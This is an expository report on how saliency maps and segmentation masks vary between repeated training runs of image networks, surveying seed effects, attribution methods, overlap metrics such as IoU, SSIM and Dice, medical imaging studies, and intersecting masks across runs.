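# Combining repeated training runs: intersecting segmentation masks and averaging saliency maps

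## Masks, saliency maps and repeated training runs

A neural network for images is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled images. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same images with the same settings gives a different network, and often a different map of which parts of an image matter. Researchers can train the network several times and combine the maps. This report covers two ways to do this. The first keeps only the pixels that every run marks (the intersection of binary masks), and the second averages continuous importance maps, called saliency maps, pixel by pixel.

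### What a seed controls

A training run is one complete training of a network from its own random starting point. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) describes the seed as the number that initialises a pseudorandom number generator. The generator typically supplies the starting weights. It may also determine the order of the training examples and which units of the network dropout randomly disables at each training step. Many runs also use it for augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. The architecture, data and settings make up the training procedure, which stays fixed from run to run. Training with each seed samples one model from the distribution of models that the procedure can produce.

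Fixing the random seed does not guarantee an identical rerun, because some randomness does not depend on the seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point to the low-level software that does the arithmetic on graphics processors, which typically runs nondeterministically to save time. Users can turn this behaviour off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the paper's test, but they cannot control it with a seed.

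Summers and Dinneen also measured how much such networks differ. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the other sources constant. Accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Yet two networks that differed only in their starting weights gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images, on average. Accuracy doesn't measure which images a network gets wrong, so two networks can have the same accuracy and still be different functions. Disagreement between two networks with 90% accuracy can range from 0%, if they make exactly the same errors, to 20%, if they have no errors in common. The measured 10.7% is about halfway between the two.

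The other sources of randomness gave almost the same figure, between 10.5% and 10.7%. Summers and Dinneen trace this to the instability of training itself. They changed a single starting weight by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows and retrained with everything else the same. After three passes through the data, one network had 41% accuracy and the other 31%, though both finished near 90%. Over repeated trials, this change produced roughly as much variability as any other source.

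In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two identical copies of a network without any random noise and disturbed one copy once. Changing as little as one weight early in training led the copies to different solutions, but a change late in training did not. Networks that started from weights already trained on another task (pre-trained weights) were orders of magnitude more stable, although their stability varied a good deal between tasks. Repeated runs from the same pre-trained weights may therefore resemble one another partly because of their shared starting point.

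Explanations also vary between training runs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats variation of importance maps between seeds as a known fact. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports very different explanation patterns from different seeds in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

### Other ways to obtain several models

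Several common techniques also produce a collection of models, but they vary something other than the seed. Cross-validation trains each model on a different part of the data, so the models differ in their training data as well as in their random choices. Checkpoints are copies of one network saved at different points in a single run. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs the same network many times. Changing the architecture changes which functions training can reach.

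*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared some of these directly. Checkpoints from one run largely agreed in their predictions, and networks sampled by dropout stayed close to the run they came from. Networks trained from separate random starts disagreed far more at similar accuracy, and the gap was larger for harder problems and stronger networks. Maps from ten checkpoints of one run are therefore more like repeated maps of that run than like maps from ten separate runs.

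A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different seeds and used together. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rank it as the gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty, though they add that its advantage shrinks once the individual networks have well-calibrated confidence. They write that checkpoints from one run typically stay within one region of similar solutions, and that Monte Carlo dropout, a widely used baseline that needs little compute, tends to underestimate uncertainty. The compute needed for separate runs rises in proportion to their number, and five networks is a common choice.

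Bethard warns that varying only the seed yields a "small biased slice" of the models an architecture can produce, because all the other settings stay fixed. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand say they would ideally average over architectures as well, but that it is not obvious which architectures would make a fair set.

### Output and explanation

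For a single image, p is a pixel and k is a training run, numbered from 1 to K. The mask from run k gives each pixel a value M_k(p), which is 1 if the pixel is marked and 0 if it is not. The saliency map, or heatmap, from run k gives each pixel a real-valued score S_k(p) for its importance to the network's prediction.

Masks usually come from a segmentation network, which learns from images with labelled regions. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014), for example, describes a network trained with a penalty for errors at every pixel. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains that such a network typically computes class probabilities for each pixel, and a threshold turns them into a decision. The network's output is a mask that marks where something is, and anyone with a reference outline can count the mask's wrong pixels.

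A saliency map comes from a classifier, a network that gives one label to the whole image. The map is computed after training to find out what the prediction depended on. As Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) emphasise in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, this requires only image labels, not labelled regions.

Comparing a saliency map with a reference outline cannot show whether the map is right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlights pixels on the leaf. Marking the leaf would be a mistake in a segmentation mask of the butterfly, but it may be accurate in a classifier's saliency map, because the leaf may have contributed to the label. The researchers found no empirical test that could distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the explanation method, so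 they argued from axioms.

A threshold turns a saliency map into something that looks like a segmentation mask. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, keep the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected piece. Simonyan and colleagues take the top 5% of pixels as a first guess at the object and extend it with a colour-based procedure. The thresholded map is still an explanation, because a 1 means that the pixel's importance score passed the threshold, not that the pixel belongs to the object. The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between runs. A top-5% rule marks the same number of pixels in every run (ties aside), but under a share-of-maximum rule one extreme pixel can raise the threshold and shrink the region.

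### Three attribution methods

An attribution method is the procedure that computes a saliency map from a trained network.

**Input gradients.** Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the score for a class with respect to each pixel. The size of the derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change the score. For colour images, they take the largest magnitude across the colour channels. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, but it misses features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

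**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image x. For a network output F, the score of pixel p is

S(p) = (x(p) − x′(p)) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(p)] dα

with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness; in the example above, x receives the full score of 1. In practice a sum of 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) this remains the most widely used method of its family.

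In **Grad-CAM**, Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids. They weight each map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in the map, then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero. In the older networks they studied, the result has only 14 × 14 cells, so when enlarged to the size of the image it can show a region but no fine detail.

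Input gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its weights produce it. If two training runs give different Integrated Gradients maps for the same image and baseline, they have learned different functions.

Other methods depend much less on what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative gradients in the backward pass, did not. Integrated Gradients maps changed in part. The shape of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Guided Backpropagation maps would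 presumably look alike across training runs whatever the networks had learned, so their agreement would be little evidence that the networks had learned the same thing.

### Measuring overlap and similarity

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two masks. It divides the number of pixels that both masks mark by the number that at least one of them marks:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two runs mark 100 pixels each and share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. When one mask is the reference, the IoU equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. The same shift lowers the IoU more for small masks than for large ones. Two 10 × 10 squares, one shifted one pixel sideways from the other, have an IoU of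 0.82, while two 100 × 100 squares with the same shift have an IoU of 0.98.

Objects tend to sit in similar places, so zero is also not always the right baseline for IoU. *AtomEx* (2026) compared explanation regions between seeds for two classes and measured IoUs of 0.55 and 0.75, against 0.16 and 0.17 when the second region came from a different image. Sometimes a low IoU is the desired result. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) thresholded its saliency maps at 0.5 and found an IoU of only 0.042 between masks from a trained network and masks from randomised copies, which is good evidence that the masks depend on learned weights.

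The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two continuous maps. It slides a small window over both and computes, at each position, the means μ₁ and μ₂, the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the covariance σ₁₂. In the usual form that Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, set out, the local score is

(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

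where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. SSIM is the average of the local scores. It equals 1 only for identical images and can fall below zero where the two patterns run opposite to each other.

Engineers built SSIM to judge compressed images and video, and applying it to saliency maps requires care. Where both maps are blank, the formula gives 1, so a large empty background raises the score. Public implementations also differ in window shape, rescaling and how they treat borders, so SSIM values from two papers may not be comparable.

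### Two reasons to look at a saliency map

Sometimes the goal is to understand one particular network. A hospital may want to check whether its classifier relies on something improper, such as a scanner's label in the corner of the image. In other cases, Woerl and colleagues describe the network as only an "auxiliary tool". In their example, a researcher uses a classifier that predicts the course of a disease from tissue images to learn which visual features of the tissue go with a good or bad prognosis. The researcher is not especially interested in how this one classifier decides.

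For that second kind of question, the starting weights and the order of examples are irrelevant, but they still affect the map. Woerl and colleagues call such influences extrinsic because they have nothing to do with the disease, and found that the resulting noise often exceeds the signal in a single run's map. Combining many runs reduces this noise, although the answer still depends on the architecture, the data and the attribution method.

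Combined maps are a poor guide to a single deployed network because they can hide features that only that network relies on. Suppose a hospital trains ten networks and uses one, and only that one relies on the scanner label. The hospital needs to know this, but intersecting the ten thresholded maps would drop the label, and averaging them would shrink its score to about a tenth.

If the hospital instead deploys all ten models as a deep ensemble, the explanation should cover their combined prediction. Integrated Gradients fits this case especially well because it is linear, as Sundararajan and colleagues show. If the ensemble averages its members' scores, the mean of the members' maps, computed with a common baseline, is exactly the ensemble's own map.

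## How much saliency maps and masks change between runs

Combining runs is only worth the compute if single runs differ. For saliency maps, researchers have measured this difference directly by retraining a classifier and comparing the maps each copy produces for the same image. For segmentation networks, they have mostly compared each run with a reference outline, which gives less information about how much the runs differ from one another.

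### Signal and noise across thirty networks

Woerl and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset. The architectures were VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101, standard image classifiers named for their number of layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which contains photographs in ten classes such as golf balls, churches and parachutes. On Imagenette, the ResNet18 networks all reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one to another.

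For each image, they computed the mean μ(p) and the standard deviation σ(p) of every pixel's score over the 30 maps. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the overall size of the mean map by the overall size of the standard deviations:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖ = √(Σ μ(p)²) / √(Σ σ(p)²)

where both sums run over all pixels. If every pixel scored 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5 everywhere and the SNR would be 1.

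The ratio also gives an idea of how much of one map carries over to the next run. If we multiply the maps of two independent runs pixel by pixel and add up the products, the expected sum is ‖μ‖². For a map multiplied by itself, the expected sum is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The shared fraction is therefore SNR²/(1 + SNR²). For ResNet18's input gradients on Imagenette, which have an SNR of 0.589, about 26% is shared between runs and the other 74% is specific to the particular run.

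The comparison also covered some other popular methods. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline image. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, and SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by averaging over many combinations of features. The table gives the SNR on Imagenette and the shared fraction for ResNet18.

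| Attribution method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Shared fraction (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 13% |
| Input gradients | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 30% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 32% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 33% |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 50% |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 58% |
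| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 85% |

Only Grad-CAM has more signal than noise. Integrated Gradients fixes a known defect of input gradients, but its maps vary only slightly less between runs. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with signal-to-noise ratios for ResNet18 from 0.365 (SHAP) to 1.593 (top-layer Grad-CAM).

The lowest ratios are slightly too high. The mean of 30 maps of pure noise is not exactly zero, so even maps with nothing in common would have an SNR of about 1/√30, or 0.18. Differences in overall scale lower the SNR, because a run whose scores are all twice as large adds to the measured noise even if its pattern is identical. But scale cannot explain much of the result. To reduce the SNR to 0.589 on its own, the scale would need a standard deviation 1.7 times its mean, which is implausible for networks with nearly equal accuracy.

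Grad-CAM's lead in SNR is harder to judge because its standard form gives no negative scores to cancel out positive ones in the mean. If every pixel took an independent, uniformly random value between 0 and 1 in each run, the SNR would be 1.73 (a mean of 0.5 over a standard deviation of 0.29), although the maps would have no pattern in common. Grad-CAM's SNR is therefore not strictly comparable with that of methods that give both positive and negative scores. However, ranking the methods by SSIM on four example images gave much the same order, except that LIME did somewhat worse. Part of Grad-CAM's steadiness is probably real, but it comes with very coarse maps.

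Woerl and colleagues also inspected the maps by eye. For one photograph of a golf ball, the region highlighted by a single network had almost no overlap with the one in the mean map. They picked such examples by hand for their variability, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They found no correlation between how well the networks predicted an image and how noisy its maps were, so a confident, correct prediction doesn't indicate that the map is repeatable.

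### Randomness in the attribution method

Some of this noise may come from the saliency methods rather than from training. LIME, SmoothGrad and common implementations of SHAP draw random samples, so they can give different maps for the same network and image. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and Grad-CAM don't use random sampling. Woerl and colleagues define every saliency method as deterministic, so their ratios for the sampling methods may combine randomness from training with randomness from sampling. SHAP may rank last partly because too few samples were drawn.

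Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate the two with the law of total variance. Let θ stand for the trained network and ξ for the random draws inside the attribution method, independent of θ. Let m(p; θ) be the score that pixel p would get from network θ after averaging over all possible draws. Then

Var[S(p)] = Var_θ[m(p; θ)] + E_θ[Var_ξ(S(p) | θ)]

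The first term, model variability, is the variation that would remain if the attribution method had no randomness. The second, explainer variability, is the variation between repeated maps of one network, averaged over networks. Chen and colleagues computed one LIME explanation per network in their experiments on classifiers for faults in electrical power signals. They note that this measures the total variation but cannot separate the two terms.

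Computing several maps for each network separates the variance caused by LIME's random sampling from the variance between networks. Suppose a researcher trains 10 networks and computes 5 LIME maps for each. At some pixel, the scores from the same network have a variance of 4 on average, and the 10 network means have a variance of 3. Each mean of 5 maps still contains 4/5 = 0.8 of LIME's variance, which leaves 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 for the networks. With only one map per network, the total variance would be about 6.2, almost two thirds of it from LIME. In that case, drawing more LIME samples would reduce the variance with far less computation than training more networks.

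An attribution method that itself needs training adds another random seed. *AtomEx* trains an explanation model to imitate a vision transformer, and its IoUs of 0.55 and 0.75 appear to compare different seeds of the explanation model. If so, they measure how much the explainer varies between runs. The explanations divide the marked region into parts, such as the roof of a school bus. Among the pixels marked under both seeds, 73% (beagles) and 87% (school buses) lay in matching parts, compared with 29% and 35% when the second explanation came from a different image. Explanations from different seeds differed mostly in which pixels they marked.

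### What makes maps noisier

To find out which features of a network matter, Woerl and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images on which networks train quickly. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters (the width) from 4 to 128, switched nonlinear operations on and off, and trained 20 networks for every combination.

Wider networks gave steadier input gradients, with the SNR growing roughly as the square root of the width. The researchers attribute this to averaging over many parallel paths through the network. Adding layers lowered the SNR. Among the larger networks, ResNet101's input gradients were likewise noisier than ResNet18's on both datasets, although its top-layer Grad-CAM maps on Imagenette were less noisy.

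Nonlinearity had the largest effect. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, made the maps much less consistent between runs. Linear networks with a single layer produced by far the most consistent maps. Training such a network is a convex problem, so there are no separate local minima for different runs to end up in. A linear network with several layers still computes a linear function, but its training is no longer convex, and its maps were noisier. The variation therefore seems to depend on how many different solutions training can reach, as well as on how complicated the final function is.

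Other choices made less difference. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, another way of rescaling activations inside the network, raised the SNR of ResNet18 only from 0.694 to 0.702. A slower, more conventional training schedule gave 0.79, so the fast schedule used in the main experiments does not fully explain the noise.

Giving every network the same starting weights raised the SNR from 0.694 to 0.830. (This baseline differs from the 0.589 in the table, so 0.830 is best compared only with 0.694.) The noise variance relative to the signal, 1/SNR², fell by about 30%, from 2.08 to 1.45. Most of the noise therefore remained and must come from other random choices, such as the order of the examples, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that any one source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge. Fixing the starting weights also has a drawback that the SNR doesn't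 show, because the effect of those particular weights on every map now counts as signal, although other starting weights would have a different effect.

With very little data, the starting weights can affect which features saliency selects more than the choice of training samples does. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) applied gradient saliency to tables of molecular measurements, rather than images, to pick out stress-related features in 13 coral samples. Runs with different seeds scored between 0.00 and 0.06 on an index where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means identical selections. Networks with the same starting weights but different training samples agreed more, scoring 0.13 to 0.30. A t-test, which involves no training, selected the same features every time. This is an extreme case, because thirteen samples barely constrain which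 features a network relies on.

Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. *The Explainability Illusion* has since trained several with a contrastive objective, using three seeds per configuration. In one configuration, the three seeds led to three different outcomes, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. The training data affected how likely each outcome was but did not determine it.

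Coarse summaries of saliency maps can be stable even when individual maps vary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* divides images into a 16 × 16 grid, ranks the cells by their contribution, and correlates these rankings between models trained for different purposes. For both architectures tested, the correlations changed little when the seeds changed. This does not contradict the pixel-level results, because a correlation over many cells can stay similar while individual maps change. It suggests that studying a model's general reliance on certain regions may require fewer runs than studying particular pixels.

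### Consistency and reliability in medical images

Medical images are where unstable maps could do the most harm, and several groups have retrained networks on them. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pre-trained classifier, to detect oedema (excess fluid) on chest X-rays. They computed SHAP maps from different runs and then trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell from a map alone which of two runs had produced it. If M is the accuracy of this second classifier, the consistency of the maps is

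C = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of runs. Pure guessing (M = 0.5) gives a consistency of 100%, and perfect identification gives 0%. The result for the X-rays was about 33%, which corresponds to correct identification in roughly 83% of cases. With Integrated Gradients the consistency was 17%, or about 92% correct.

The 33% consistency score depends on how well logistic regression can tell which network produced a map, so it is not the share of the map that two runs have in common. Suppose that one network always gives a slightly higher score to a pixel in the corner, and that the maps are otherwise identical. Logistic regression could identify the network every time, and the consistency would be 0%, although a doctor would see no difference. Conversely, two networks may highlight different places on each image, but if those differences have no regular pattern across images, the classifier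 can only guess and the consistency is high. The score therefore shows that maps differ recognisably between runs, but not how large the differences are. For that, Watson and colleagues rely on example images, in which some of the differences fall on the heart and lungs and others on the background.

The paper contrasts the 33% with 94% for support vector machines, classifiers whose training is convex. The 94% comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, not X-rays. Ordinary networks scored between 0% and 7% on MNIST, so the gap is even larger on the same data. The support vector machine result agrees with the steadiness of the one-layer linear networks on FashionMNIST. The X-ray networks may have done better than the digit networks partly because they all started from the same pre-trained weights.

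In *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds to distinguish the brain scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease from those of 512 healthy people. The same area could receive positive scores in one run and negative scores in another. They ranked the scores within each map to remove differences in scale, then adapted the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which normally measures agreement between human raters, to compare the ten networks. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. None of the six attribution methods, which included Grad-CAM and a variant of SHAP, scored above 0.5.

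The low reliability may be due as much to weak classifiers as to the attribution methods, because networks that have learned little about a disease have little in common for their maps to show. The networks had an overall accuracy of 0.75, and healthy people make up 76% of the dataset. If the test set had the same mix, a program that called everyone healthy would have done as well. Shi and colleagues also report much lower accuracy on the Alzheimer's cases.

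Du, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, trained chest X-ray classifiers five times, changing only the starting weights. The IoU between the thresholded saliency maps and regions that radiologists had outlined varied substantially between runs. A saliency method validated against expert outlines on a single run could therefore score well or badly by luck.

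### Saliency maps against localisation networks

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps with the output of localisation networks on two collections of chest X-rays. One has outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has boxes around signs of pneumonia. For each collection they trained two copies of InceptionV3, a standard classifier, and used SSIM to compare the copies' saliency maps. As a benchmark, they trained two U-Net segmentation networks on the pneumothorax outlines and two RetinaNet detection networks on the pneumonia boxes.

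On pneumothorax, the two U-Nets had a mean SSIM of 0.976. The eight saliency methods ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, which divides the image into regions and scores whole regions using Integrated Gradients. The gap was smaller on pneumonia, where XRAI (0.836) scored higher than RetinaNet (0.802). SmoothGrad was again the lowest, at 0.270.

Arun and colleagues took an SSIM of 0.5 as the minimum for an acceptable map, because it is the midpoint between 0 and 1. Their supplement contains better reference values. They repeated the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues and measured how similar the map remained. They also computed the SSIM between maps of different images from the same trained network, and counted a method as sensitive to the weights only if randomising them brought the SSIM below that level. Setting these numbers beside the ones for retraining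 changes the picture:

| Method and dataset | Two training runs, same image | Trained and randomised network, same image | Same network, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.814 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.565 | 0.314 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.253 | 0.315 |

XRAI fails the randomisation test on both datasets. On pneumothorax, its map from a trained network was more similar to the map from a network with random weights than to the map from a second trained network. The maps from the two trained networks agreed hardly more than maps of two different patients. XRAI probably fails because it takes the outlines of its regions from the image, so its maps share those outlines whatever the network has learned. High repeatability of this kind is not a reason to prefer XRAI. With SmoothGrad,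 maps of the same X-ray from two runs were less alike than maps of different X-rays from one network, so each network seems to have its own texture that appears in all its maps.

Guided Backpropagation passed the test, which at first appears to contradict Adebayo and colleagues. But it passed very narrowly on pneumothorax (0.355, with a limit of 0.359), and only once the randomisation had reached the lowest layer.

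The classifiers and the U-Nets were also trained very differently. The outlines gave every U-Net run the same target for each pixel, but nothing in the classifiers' training rewarded different runs for using the same pixels. A classifier might recognise a pneumothorax from the chest tube used to treat it, a possibility raised in the paper, and that tube may lie mostly outside the outline. Some of the difference in repeatability would therefore remain even with a perfect attribution method. However, the classifiers had the advantage of starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, while the U-Nets started from scratch.

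Arun and colleagues recommend segmentation or detection networks for locating abnormalities, and their accuracy results support this. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which rewards finding the outlined pixels without marking others. The U-Net reached 0.404 and the best saliency method 0.224. Using the average of all the training and validation outlines as the map for every patient gave 0.142, which was as good as or better than most of the saliency methods. It is less clear that a localisation network's output is also five times as repeatable as a SmoothGrad map, because SSIM favours the U-Nets for a reason unrelated to where they mark the disease.

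### Small masks on an empty background

If two masks of a 100 × 100 pixel image each mark a 10 × 10 pixel square, and the squares don't overlap, the masks differ on 200 of the 10,000 pixels and match on the other 98%. Yet their IoU is 0, because they have no marked pixel in common.

SSIM gives almost as high a score, even though the two masks do not overlap at all. Suppose that it uses a 7 × 7 window, which fits into the image at 94 × 94 = 8,836 positions, and that the squares lie well away from each other and from the border. The window touches each square at 16 × 16 = 256 positions, where one mask has marked pixels and the other has none, so the local score is practically 0. At the remaining 8,324 positions both masks are blank and the score is exactly 1, which makes the average about 0.94.

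A pneumothorax usually covers a small part of an X-ray, so the U-Nets' score of 0.976 is compatible with either good or rather poor overlap. The U-Nets output probabilities rather than a thresholded mask, but this changes little because Arun and colleagues scaled the probabilities to whole numbers from 0 to 255, which turns anything below about 0.002 into zero. Gradient maps have no such blank areas because nearly every pixel gets a small positive or negative score, so random differences in the background lower their SSIM. RetinaNet's boxes cover more of the image and include detections with probabilities as low as 1%, which may be why its score was lower than the U-Nets'.

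The study measured accuracy with precision-recall curves because the diseased regions are small, but it did not account for their size when measuring repeatability. Comparing the IoU between thresholded maps with a baseline from different patients would have been a fairer test for both kinds of network.

Segmentation researchers often use the Dice score for this purpose:

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

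For a single pair of masks, the Dice score contains the same information as IoU, since IoU = Dice/(2 − Dice), but its values are higher. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) explains that a network that marks nothing gets a Dice score of zero, however much background it has right. In *Automatic Neuronal Activity Segmentation in Fast Four Dimensional Spatio-Temporal Fluorescence Imaging* (2025), two networks for finding active neurons agreed on 96% of the test data, but their Dice score was only 0.79, equivalent to an IoU of 0.65. The networks had learned from separate halves of the training data, so they differed in more than the seed.

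### How much segmentation masks vary

Renard, Guedria and colleagues (2020), in *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation*, found only one earlier paper on how randomness in training affects medical segmentation. That paper reported differences between repeated runs, but no significant differences in their scores. Training with several seeds has since become more common, and the scores usually stay close together.

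*Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement* reports standard deviations in Dice of only 0.0005 to 0.0011 across three seeds for skin lesions. Scores for street scenes and general photographs vary more. *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) reports mean IoUs of 57.97%, 58.73% and 59.67% for three seeds of the same system. *LUMA* (2026) measured an average standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points on ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes, and 0.11 on the street scenes of Cityscapes. It estimates that two single runs on ADE20K will differ by more than 1.4 points in about one case in twenty.

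Even small differences between runs can change which model looks best. In the skin-lesion study, the new model scored 0.0010 higher than a standard U-Net on average, but with one of the three seeds it scored lower than both models it was compared with. *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* (2026) concluded that five seeds were too few to confirm individual Dice differences of 0.005 to 0.02 between two training objectives. Significance tests that pair results image by image do not resolve this uncertainty because they do not directly assess variation across seeds, as *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) points out.

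Runs seem to diverge more on images that don't resemble the training data. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* trained a network with five seeds to outline polyps in images of the bowel. On test images from the same collections as the training data, the mean Dice scores were 0.915 and 0.918, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. On two other collections, the means fell to 0.765 and 0.744, and the standard deviations rose to 0.014 and 0.020.

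All these figures measure how well each run matches a reference. As with classifier accuracy, similar scores do not imply similar outputs. If the reference and two masks each contain 100 pixels, and each mask shares 90 pixels with the reference, both masks have a Dice score of 0.90 against the reference, but their Dice score with each other can be anywhere from 0.80 to 1. Measuring how much masks vary between runs therefore requires comparing the masks with each other.

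Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain but Useful*, did so with FastSurfer, a network that divides brain scans into anatomical regions. They trained it with 15 seeds while keeping the order of the training examples fixed, so the seeds controlled the starting weights and dropout. For each region, they took the lowest Dice score among all 105 pairs of runs. They also trained FastSurfer with tiny random rounding errors in every arithmetic operation. Largely the same regions were unstable under both kinds of disturbance (rank correlation 0.877). Disagreement between runs therefore seems to depend more on the region than on what makes the runs differ.

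To judge how large the variation was, Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues also applied rounding errors to FreeSurfer, an older program that doesn't use a neural network and whose output FastSurfer is trained to reproduce. FastSurfer varied more than FreeSurfer in every region of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Of the 33 deeper regions, FastSurfer varied more in 12, less in 3, and not significantly differently in the other 18. The retrained networks still performed about as well as an undisturbed one, and the researchers regard the differing segmentations as anatomically valid.

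When a method has no outlines to learn from, the regions themselves can change between runs. *DCA* (2025) divides the brain into regions by clustering activity patterns. Five runs on the same recording had an average Dice score of 0.81. They differed even though the network's seed was fixed, because another step starts from random cluster centres. Most disagreements arose where one run kept a large region whole and another split it into smaller ones.

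The 0.81 is an average, whereas the FastSurfer study reports the lowest score among all pairs. The two are not comparable, because the lowest score can only stay the same or fall as more runs are added.

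## Taking the intersection of masks

When repeated runs mark different pixels, the most cautious way to combine them is to keep only the pixels that all of them mark. In terms of the masks M_1 to M_K, this intersection is a product:

I(p) = M_1(p) × M_2(p) × … × M_K(p)

The product is 1 if every mask has a 1 at pixel p, and 0 otherwise. The rule has no settings to choose, but its result depends heavily on the number of runs.

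### How likely a pixel is to survive

Let q_p be the probability that a single run marks pixel p. With data and settings fixed, the runs are independent draws from the same distribution of models, so the probability that all K of them mark the pixel is

P(I(p) = 1) = q_p^K

If all runs start from the same pre-trained weights, q_p describes only networks trained from those weights. Neighbouring pixels in a mask tend to appear or disappear together, but this does not affect the formula, which treats each pixel separately. The expected size of the intersection is the sum of q_p^K over all pixels.

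A pixel that 95% of runs would mark has a 77% chance of staying in the intersection of five runs and a 60% chance with ten. For a pixel that 90% of runs would mark, the chances fall to 59% and 35%. A stray pixel that 5% of runs would mark stays in the intersection of two runs once in 400 cases, and of five runs about three times in ten million. The intersection therefore removes almost all stray pixels, but it also removes many pixels that nearly every run marks.

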